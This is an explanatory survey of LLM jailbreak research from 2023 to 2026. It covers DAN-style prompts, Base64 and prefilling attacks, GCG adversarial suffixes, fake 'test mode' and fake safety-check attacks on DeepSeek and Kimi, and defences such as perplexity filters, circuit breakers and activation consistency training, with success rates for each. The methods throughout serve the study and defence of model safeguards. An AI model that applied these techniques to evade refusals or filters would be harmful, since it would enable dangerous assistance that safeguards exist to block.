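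The researchers then tested five prompts from each of the eleven largest groups. They paired these prompts with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules excluded, and asked each question five times. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, it answered 68.5% on average, and 99.8% with the most effective prompt.

The 41% shows that the model had not learned to refuse many of the questions. It answered 96.7% of those about political lobbying, for instance, and some jailbreaks made it refuse more of them. Questions about illegal activity are a better test. ChatGPT answered 5.3% of these without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, was no better at resisting jailbreaks, with rates of 1.3%, 54.4% and 100% on the same questions.

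### Patches and new wordings

OpenAI kept updating its models, and people kept rewriting their prompts. The participants whom Inie and colleagues interviewed already regarded prompts as fragile, because one that worked today might fail tomorrow. To measure this, Shen and colleagues tried the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
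|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first update changed almost nothing, even though some of the most effective prompts had been online for months. The November update stopped most of them, but the model still answered the same share of questions when they were asked without a jailbreak, so it had not become more cautious about the questions themselves. It seems to have recognised the known jailbreak prompts rather than the harm, since it refused even to add one and one when the sum came with one of them.

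This made the protection easy to get around. Altering a tenth of the words in the most effective prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Prompts from the smaller groups, which fewer people had seen, also remained more effective, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed, so these results may reflect further training, a separate filter or both.

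### Two explanations for why refusals fail

By spring 2023 there were hundreds of jailbreaks but no agreed explanation of why they worked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes, both of which follow from how developers train chatbots.

They called the first *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on whose methods GPT-4 built, shows the conflict in its training formula. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to make the following as large as possible:

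E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(t)]

Here r is the score that the model of human preferences gives to answer y for prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before this stage. KL measures how far the probabilities of π's answers have moved from those of π₀, and t is ordinary text of the kind used in pre-training. The first term rewards answers that people prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. The other two terms, weighted by β and γ, reward the model for staying close to π₀ and for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

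An attacker can therefore write a request that makes refusal conflict strongly with the other aims. One attack asks the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The phrase is harmless, so the model's training to follow instructions favours writing it. Ordinary text that opens with enthusiastic agreement rarely turns into a refusal, so the most likely continuation is an answer. Another attack asks the model to follow style rules that exclude the usual words of a refusal. DAN combines both methods with role-play.

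The second cause is *mismatched generalisation*. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pre-training, so a model may understand a request in a form that never appeared in its safety training. Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had been trained on enough Base64 from the internet to follow instructions written in it. Its safety training probably contained no such requests, so it had never learned to refuse them. Rare languages, unusual formats and simple ciphers can have the same effect.

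To test these ideas, the researchers tried 30 attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, which the companies had presumably tried to make their models refuse, and judged every answer by hand. The table gives the share of requests that the two stronger models answered:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
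|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Asks for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Asks for a neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Rules out the usual words of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Best role-play prompt from a public website | 75% | 0% |
| Several simple techniques combined | 94% | 81% |
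| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The pairs of rows are the evidence for competing objectives. If any odd instruction could confuse the model, a neutral opening should have worked as well as an agreeable one. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked for 7 requests and the neutral one for 2, though these numbers are small. The last row counts an attack as successful if any of 28 attempts worked, which favours the attacker. The combined attack did almost as well without that advantage. A second set of 317 requests, which the researchers had not seen when they designed the attacks, gave similar results.

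OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to 82% fewer requests for disallowed content than GPT-3.5. That figure described straightforward requests. Like KataGo's rating, it was an average and gave little idea of the worst case.

Claude's results show that targeted training could stop one kind of attack without stopping others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. Claude even refused a harmless request inside a role-play prompt, much as ChatGPT later refused to add one and one. But it still answered 38% of the requests written in Base64.

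### Why a larger model would not be enough

Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, so a larger model trained on the same objectives has the same conflict. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a larger model understands more kinds of input and safety training has to cover each of them.

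They had some direct evidence from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand requests in Base64, and it gave harmful answers to only 3% of them. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. The best role-play prompt succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%) than on GPT-4 (75%). The more capable model was thus somewhat better at resisting an old attack, but more vulnerable to one that required a skill its predecessor mostly lacked. Because the comparison covers only two models, and their safety training differed, it illustrates the argument but cannot prove it.

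The researchers suggested two responses. Developers could include human values in training from the start, instead of adding them after pre-training. They could also make safeguards as capable as the models they protect, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it.

Neither explanation is established. The researchers could not see what OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on, so they inferred the gaps from the models' behaviour. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for these failures were poorly understood. Others have used it to design new experiments. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, starts from the idea that a model may resist several attacks separately but fail when someone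 combines them in a way its safety training did not cover.

### Which of these attacks still work

The fixed tricks of 2023 have almost stopped working on the leading models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six of them, including Base64, ciphers, DAN-style role-play and requests disguised as encyclopedia articles, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Applying each trick to 7,826 harmful requests gave nearly 47,000 attempts per model. Opus 4.8 gave a harmful answer 80 times (0.17%) and Fable 5 17 times (0.04%). An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful. That is a stricter test than in 2023, but it can hardly explain such a large fall.

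A technique similar to the agreeable opening kept working for longer. Developers who use a model through its programming interface have sometimes been able to write the first words of its answer themselves, instead of asking it to begin in a certain way. In May 2025 Willison noted that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described this as "sometimes effective".

Attacks that give a plausible reason for a request, such as security training or research for a novel, have remained the most effective. Franco had another language model rewrite each harmful request once in a persuasive form. This worked on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.4% to Fable 5, but on 7.6% to the newer Fable 5.1. Programs that kept revising a request after each refusal had higher success rates, from 5% to 9% on the three models. Some of the differences between models arose because Fable 5 returned no text in 44% of these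 persuasion and revision attempts, and because a different attacking model wrote the requests for Fable 5.1.

In June 2026 Willison described a new weakness found by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They found that models rely heavily on writing style to tell their own reasoning from a user's words, so a user can imitate the style of a model's private reasoning and have the model treat the text as its own. The attack worked 61% of the time on average, but only 10% when the researchers reworded the same text in a different style.

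This pattern fits the two explanations fairly well. Developers can add examples of an encoding to safety training once they know about it, and known encodings are now nearly useless to attackers. A good reason for asking is harder to train against, because honest users have good reasons too, and a model that ignored them would be less helpful. The prediction about scale is harder to check, because developers have both built larger models and greatly extended safety training since 2023. The decline of the old tricks therefore does not show the effect of size alone.

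## Automated attacks on safety-trained models, 2023

People wrote the first ChatGPT jailbreaks by hand, although programs had been finding adversarial images since 2014. In the summer of 2023, two overlapping groups of researchers tried to automate the search for jailbreaks too.

### Why the image method did not carry over

Image attacks such as the fast gradient sign method rely on small changes to pixel values, but an attacker can't change a token slightly and has to replace it with a different one.

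Anyone with a model's parameters can attack it by gradually adjusting its token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found such attacks relatively trivial. But the adjusted numbers usually match no real token, so they can't be entered into a public chatbot, which accepts only text.

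The attacker also needs a goal that a program can measure. A harmful answer can take many forms, and generating one takes a run of the model for every token. Carlini and colleagues therefore targeted only the first few words of the reply, which a program can score with a single run of the model.

### Weak attacks on text, strong attacks on pictures

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried two text attacks on the safety-trained chatbot Vicuna. The attacks rarely worked, but they also failed on test problems known to have solutions. The researchers built these problems around predictable phrases. For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", whatever text came before. They tried up to a million preceding texts until one produced a rare continuation, then tested whether the attacks could find any text with the same effect.

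Every problem was solvable, but ARCA, the stronger of the two attacks, solved 11.1% of them, and GBDA solved 3.1%. When the researchers increased the number of tokens each attack could set tenfold, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

Chatbots were far easier to attack through images. The researchers started from random images and followed the gradient for at most 500 steps, as Mądry and colleagues had done with image classifiers. They succeeded every time on all four chatbots they tested. LLaVA had a similar design to the others but needed changes only a fifth to a third as large.

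These chatbots convert a picture into the same kind of embeddings they use for tokens, so the experiment showed that some embeddings make a safety-trained model write harmful text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find ordinary text with the same effect. They could not prove this, because a picture can produce embeddings that match no token. A stronger text attack appeared the following month.

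### A search for agreement

Zou and colleagues added a short run of tokens, a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. With x for the request, s for the suffix and y for an opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it, they looked for the s that would

minimise Σ −log p(y | x + s)

The loss is summed over several requests and, in some versions, several models. It is small when every model is likely to begin its response by agreeing to every request. The target opening has to restate the request because a suffix could otherwise change the subject and get the model to agree to something harmless.

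Zou and colleagues named their method *greedy coordinate gradient*, or GCG. Like the 2019 search for universal triggers, it used gradients to choose candidate token swaps, then tested them on the model itself. All its parts already existed, and it differed from an earlier program, AutoPrompt, mainly in how it chose which token to replace.

They tested it on two open models, Vicuna and Meta's Llama 2. In the harder test, the attack had to make the model write a particular harmful passage word for word. In the other, they developed one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones:

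| Attack | Vicuna, exact passage | Vicuna, new requests | Llama 2, exact passage | Llama 2, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 98% | 3% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 98% | 57% | 84% |

AutoPrompt did as well as GCG on new requests to Vicuna, so breaking that model did not require GCG's new search method once the attack aimed for a reply that opened by agreeing to the request. Against Llama 2, GCG's better search made a large difference. Suffixes tailored to a single request worked on Llama 2 only 56% of the time, less often than the suffix developed on 25 requests. Optimizing for many requests at once seems to have produced a more general suffix.

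### From open models to commercial ones

Zou and colleagues also developed suffixes on versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, and pasted them unchanged into requests to commercial models. The table shows how many of 388 harmful requests each model answered:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks for an agreeable opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
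| One suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row favours the attacker, who gets four tries. The figures for Google's PaLM 2 also favour the attacker, because the researchers drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. But a single suffix raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from under 2% to nearly half, without using that model's parameters.

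The suffixes also combined well with manual rewording. One researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got answers to nearly all of them. After a certain point, longer searches produced suffixes that worked better on the open models but less often on the commercial ones, possibly because the suffixes had become too specific to the open models.

Zou and colleagues thought the low attack success rates for GPT-4 and Claude 2 might not mean that newer models were becoming more robust. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it an unusually good substitute for GPT-3.5, and nobody had tried the attack using a similar copy of GPT-4 or Claude 2. Zou and colleagues also suspected that a separate filter in Claude's chat interface had blocked some requests before the model saw them.

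Vicuna's origins do not explain why the suffixes worked on PaLM 2 or Claude 1. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper and had earlier co-written the proof for randomised smoothing, offered a hypothesis in a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023). He suggested that the models had trained on much of the same internet text and learned the same fragile patterns from it, as Ilyas and colleagues had argued for photographs.

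### What the companies blocked

The researchers told the companies about the attack a few days before publishing it, and they published only some of the suffixes. In the *New York Times*, Metz (2023) reported that Anthropic was researching ways to stop such attacks and that OpenAI was working to make its models more robust. A Google spokesperson told SC Media that the company was improving the safety classifier around its chatbot Bard (*Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models*). Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Google, called the paper "a game changer".

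In a blog post, Willison (2023) reported that he had tried a published suffix on ChatGPT and that it worked. Many of the published examples soon stopped working, according to Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could 'jailbreak' chatbots like Bard and GPT*. Kolter believed the companies had only blocked the exact text printed in the news. He demonstrated a different suffix live in December, and on the first try ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, explained how to start a car without its key. He said the suffix worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to attack.

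For a time that autumn, Kolter said, ChatGPT would begin a harmful answer and then retract it, which was a serious obstacle to the attacks. He guessed that OpenAI had added a moderation model and then removed it because it disrupted ordinary use, but he could not confirm this.

The attack also intensified the debate over open-weight models. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety called it a risk enabled by Meta's decision to let anyone download Llama 2 (*AI Safety Newsletter #17*). Meta argued, according to Metz, that open release speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks. Both points apply here, since the open models let the researchers find a weakness in closed ones and would have let a criminal do the same.

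### Filtering improbable text

Most of the suffixes were gibberish, which suggested a simple defence. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt is. For a prompt of n tokens, it computes

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The result is about 3 if the model gives each token a probability of one in 20, and about 9.2 if it gives each token one in 10,000, as it might for random fragments. The filter rejects prompts whose result is above a threshold, which Jain and colleagues set just high enough to let through every harmful request that had no suffix. A second version checks ten tokens at a time, so that a long normal request can't mask a short strange suffix.

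The filter caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on each of five open models, but the simple version also rejected about 6% of ordinary prompts, and the ten-token version about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter used alone, but thought the filter could flag prompts for closer inspection.

They then attacked the filter adaptively by making the search favour probable text as well as agreement:

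new loss = (1 − α) · (loss for agreement) + α · (log perplexity of the suffix)

With α at 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the simple filter, but only 20% passed the ten-token version. At larger values of α, the suffixes no longer helped the attacker. Shortening them from 20 tokens to ten raised the share that passed the ten-token version to 32%. An attack program working on images would normally have had no difficulty both passing a filter and helping the attacker.

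In another defence, ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before it reached the target model. Vicuna's rate of harmful answers fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without any attack, but the quality of its ordinary answers fell by about 10%. An attacker with access to the paraphrasing model could defeat this defence, and the researchers found a prompt that made such a model repeat a suffix exactly. They also tried splitting words into unusual pieces, which reduced the attack's success on Vicuna to 52%. But Vicuna then answered 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%, evidently because its safety training depended partly on words being split in the usual way.

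Jain and colleagues argued that researchers should judge a defence partly by how much computation it forces an attacker to use. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this idea for images, where attacks need little computation. GCG needed 513,000 runs of the models to produce its transferable suffixes, which took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack. This also made it impractical in 2023 to train models against fresh GCG attacks. However, the argument is weaker for universal suffixes, because once one search has found a suffix, anyone can copy it without repeating the search.

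### Jailbreaks in fluent prose

The filter's success against adaptive attacks depended on the weakness of text search programs, which Jain and colleagues acknowledged might "rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." Within about a month, two groups had published programs that produced readable jailbreaks, both named AutoDAN.

*AutoDAN* (2023), subtitled "Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models", worked on the meaning of a prompt instead of using gradients to choose single tokens. In its tests, a perplexity filter greatly weakened GCG but had no effect on the new prompts or on the original handwritten DAN. The other *AutoDAN* (2023), subtitled "Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models", kept the gradients but searched for text that was both readable and effective. Starting from scratch, it arrived at methods that people already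 used, such as setting the request in a story or asking for the answer in another language.

These prompts pass the filter because it measures only how probable the wording is. A persuasive story with a harmful purpose can be as probable as a harmless one, so a lower threshold would block more honest users without separating the two kinds of story. The filter therefore never defended against ordinary jailbreaks, only against the improbable text that one kind of search produces. The image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had the same fault.

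Google's tests on Gemini gave similar results for prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced gibberish but poorly against one that produced readable text. It was also liable to flag computer code, web addresses and mathematics because they look improbable. Researchers still use the filter as a basic test for new attacks, as in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026).

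### The comparison with images

Zou and colleagues expected language models to have the same trouble as image classifiers. They pointed out that developers almost never used the best image defences, because these needed too much computing, made the classifier less accurate and stopped only a narrow range of attacks. On the project's website, they wrote that it was unclear whether companies could ever fully fix the problem, and that the nature of deep learning might make such attacks inevitable.

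Despite a decade of failure with images, Kolter saw one reason for optimism about text. GCG's random-looking search sometimes produced a phrase that people had already discovered by hand. If separate searches keep finding the same weaknesses, there may be fewer of them than the number of possible prompts suggests, and developers might be able to fix many of them.

### Suffix attacks on the models of 2026

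Testing how well 2026 models resist this attack is harder than testing them against Base64 or DAN. A fair test requires a new search for suffixes, and outsiders can run that search directly only on open-weight models.

In June 2026, Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever solved this class of attack. The most relevant work he could point to was the company's Constitutional Classifiers, and he noted Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its model Claude Mythos. If these classifiers, which are separate from the model, are what stops the suffixes, the model itself may be as vulnerable to a new search as before.

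## Defences trained into language models, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter, so researchers also tried to make the models themselves resist jailbreaks. Some trained models on refusals or on attack prompts. Others trained a model's internal states directly, or taught it to reason about its developer's rules before answering. Designers of these defences usually reported low attack success rates, as the designers of image defences had, but several defences failed when other people attacked them.

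### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In ordinary refusal training, a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then rewards it for refusing. This works fairly well against plain requests. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight chatbot from Meta, on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The model answered 12.4% of the requests when asked directly and 84.9% under *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

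In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues offered an explanation known as *shallow alignment*: a refusal rests largely on the first few words of the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer splits into two parts:

p(harmful answer) = p(agreeable opening) · p(harmful continuation | agreeable opening)

Refusal training greatly lowers the chance that a model begins its answer to a harmful request by agreeing, but hardly changes the chance that it continues once it has begun that way. In the training examples, the refusal comes at the very start, so the model gets little practice at stopping a harmful answer already under way. Suppose training cuts the chance of an agreeable opening from 90% to 1%, while the chance that the model continues from one stays at 95%. Someone who asks directly now gets a harmful answer about 1% of the time instead of 86%,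 but someone who can write the opening for the model still gets one 95% of the time.

This also helps explain two attacks from 2023. Users asked models for an agreeable opening, and GCG automated the search for suffixes that produce one. Both attacks were attempts to raise the first probability.

### Two open-weight models in 2026

Later and much larger models still had this weakness. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tested two from China. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported in May on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kellin Pelrine, one of the three, is the amateur who beat KataGo. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three simple attacks then got past its refusals almost every time:

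| Principle of the attack | What the attacker has to control | Time to prepare | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretends the model is in an unrestricted test mode | The user's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Invents a user with special authorisation | The user's message and the operator's instructions | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefills a fake safety check that approves the request | Both of these and the opening of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

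Someone had already posted the first attack on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new one without any change. The first two attacks let the model write the opening of its answer, so shallow alignment can't be the only weakness. The jailbroken model remained nearly as good as usual at biology, chemistry and programming.

In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when they prefilled its answers with the same short text each time. The method worked in all the areas they tested, which were chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

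It is unclear whether either model was running with a filter. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API and do not mention one. Moonshot has used a filter before. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) lists one as active when Moonshot hosted the earlier Kimi K3, but none when another company hosted the same model. If a filter was running in FAR.AI's tests, it may account for some of the refusals of direct requests. It cannot explain the attacks' high success rates, because a filter can only block harmful answers, and the models would have resisted the attacks no better with training alone.

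A developer can also try to remove a dangerous skill instead of training the model to refuse. Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A jailbreak can't extract a skill that a model lacks, and a success rate of 99.4% measures how often the model helped rather than how good its help was. The earlier Kimi K3 was well behind the best models at hacking. In an evaluation published by NIST, British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop working attacks on software.

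### Training on attack prompts

Adversarial training was the most successful training-only defence for image classifiers, but in 2023 it took too much computation to be practical against GCG. By early 2024, HarmBench had introduced R2D2, a small model trained to withstand GCG.

R2D2 resisted GCG well. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to R2D2, compared with 88.7% for Mistral 7B, an open chatbot of the same size with ordinary refusal training. But R2D2 was much weaker against other kinds of attack. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request in fluent prose until the target complies, succeeded 59.9% of the time, not far below its 69.5% against Mistral 7B. Prefilling succeeded 46.9% of the time. Adversarially trained image classifiers had likewise resisted mainly the kind of change they had trained on.

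R2D2 was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.0 on a ten-point test where Mistral 7B scored 7.6. Its makers had fine-tuned it only on example answers, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

### Circuit breakers

After leading the work on GCG, Andy Zou led a team that wanted a defence that did not depend on predicting attacks. They reasoned that attackers can word a prompt in countless ways, but the model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer. If training disrupts those states, the wording should no longer matter.

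An internal state is a list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for each token. Zou and colleagues trained a copy of a model on two collections of text, one harmful and one harmless, and compared its states with those of the original model. The copy learned to minimise

a · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + b · ‖k − k₀‖

Here h₀ and h are the original's and the copy's states on harmful text, and k₀ and k are their states on harmless text. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term turns the copy's states on harmful text away from the original's until the two are at right angles, and the maximum stops training from turning them further. The second term keeps the copy's states on harmless text close to the original's. At the start of training b is zero, and by the end a and b are equal.

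A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the internal states the researchers wanted to disrupt. They therefore deleted the requests from the collection of harmful examples and left only the answers, so that the model processed harmful text without a request to refuse. When a model trained this way begins a harmful answer, its internal states shift towards a refusal or nonsense, and the answer breaks off.

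The table shows how often attacks succeeded on two models before and after this training:

| Attack | Mistral 7B, refusal training | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, refusal training | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
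| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The models performed almost as well as before on standard tests. Another version of Llama 3, called Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with related methods. Every attack in the table failed against it except the one that altered embeddings, which succeeded 7.9% of the time.

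The prefilling results show that training can make refusals less shallow. A circuit breaker acts throughout the answer, so it can still stop the model after an agreeable opening. But the attacks in these tests were mostly standard ones that predated circuit breakers. The argument that wording doesn't matter also assumes that every harmful answer passes through states like those in the training data, and an adaptive attacker would look for an answer that doesn't.

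Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported the first retest. It repeated the attack on embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token, and found that the original version was very sensitive to step size. Three simple changes, including a different optimiser and several generated answers for each attack, raised the success rate from 15.7% on Mistral 7B and 9.6% on Llama 3 to 100% on both. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so circuit breakers gave no measurable protection against it.

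An attacker needs the model's parameters to change embeddings, and Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for models that companies keep private. The attack matters for open-weight models, which most need defences that work through training alone. It did not show whether circuit breakers would stop a determined attacker who could only type text.

### Twelve defences attacked again

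That test came in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and other organisations. They picked whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence and adapted it:

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
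| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training only | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector | 90% or more |
| | PromptGuard | 90% or more |
| | Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A secret kept from the attacker | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For the training-only defences, the reported rate had been 2% for MetaSecAlign, and circuit breakers had averaged 3.8% and 9.8% on the two models. The rates in the table come from different sets of tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

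The attack on circuit breakers used reinforcement learning. A language model without safety training proposed a prompt, received the target's answer and a score, and tried again, up to five times. The researchers ran 32 such sessions for each request and trained the attacking model to write more prompts like those that had scored well. The score combined input from a judge with the probability that the target gave to a harmful answer. Users of a hosted chatbot usually can't see that probability, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can. Because an attacking model can learn to earn high scores without succeeding, Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

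StruQ and MetaSecAlign are defences against prompt injection. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate, marked parts of the input and trains the model to follow only instructions in the instruction part. MetaSecAlign gives the model two responses to a document containing a planted instruction and trains it to prefer the one that ignores that instruction. Successful attacks on these defences usually imitated instructions from the company running the system.

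MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so a comparison of the two shows what the extra training achieved:

| Model | Standard fixed attack | Adapted attack | Median number of tries before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The training stopped most copies of a known attack and more than doubled the number of attempts a new attack needed. An attacker who could make a few dozen attempts still nearly always succeeded.

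Nasr and colleagues compare the three training-only defences with early adversarial training for images. They think a model trained on a fixed or weak set of attacks learns to resist only those attacks. They also think training gives meaningful robustness only when it produces fresh attacks against the current model, as Mądry and colleagues had done, and then only against attacks of that type. This explanation fits circuit breakers less well, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers rather than on attacks.

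People did better than the programs. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who planted instructions for AI assistants to find. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

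Schwinn and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion about jailbreaks from 2024 work by Nathaniel Li and others, in which people attacked defended models over several turns of conversation and the defences did not hold. Most automated tests put the whole attack into one message, so a defence can do well in them without being tested against someone who begins with a harmless question and adjusts to each reply.

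### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In late 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, which trains such a model to reason through the developer's written safety rules before deciding whether to refuse.

Training a model to reason about requests addresses a weakness of earlier refusal training. Wei and colleagues had argued in 2023 that safeguards need to be as capable as the model they protect. A model that reasons about a disguised request can use all its abilities to work out what the user wants, instead of reacting to surface features that resemble its training examples.

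However, an attacker can also influence the text of the reasoning. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) lists several failures. Some models recognised a request as harmful early in their reasoning, then gradually reasoned their way to treating it as harmless. One attack imitated the safety reasoning that a model shows its users. Another made models reason at great length, which made them less likely to refuse. Shah and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence that more reasoning has not made models as safe as their designers hoped.

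Shah and colleagues also measured how well five open-weight reasoning models resisted attack with only their developers' training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 12.2% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning to 30%. When they trained an attacking program against each model, it succeeded on 94% of harmful requests to GPT-OSS-20B and 97% of those to Phi-4-reasoning.

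### Activation consistency training

Shah and colleagues then tested *activation consistency training*, the defence with the best results so far against a trained attacker. The method, which Alex Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it would the plain one. Shah and colleagues adapted it to reasoning models in May 2026.

Each training example is a pair of prompts, one making a harmful request plainly and the other disguising it, for instance as a question from a chemistry teacher. The wording may have nothing in common, but both prompts end with the same few tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. There are usually about six of these. By the time the model has processed them, its internal states reflect what it has read, and it has not yet begun to reason or answer. The training minimises

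Σ ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h₀ is the state of the original model on the plain request, h is the state of the model in training on the disguised one, and the sum covers every layer and each of the shared tokens. The original model usually refuses the plain request, so the trained model learns to enter the state that leads to a refusal. A second term of the same kind keeps its states on ordinary requests unchanged. Circuit breakers push harmful states away from where they were, whereas this method pulls them towards a state the model already has.

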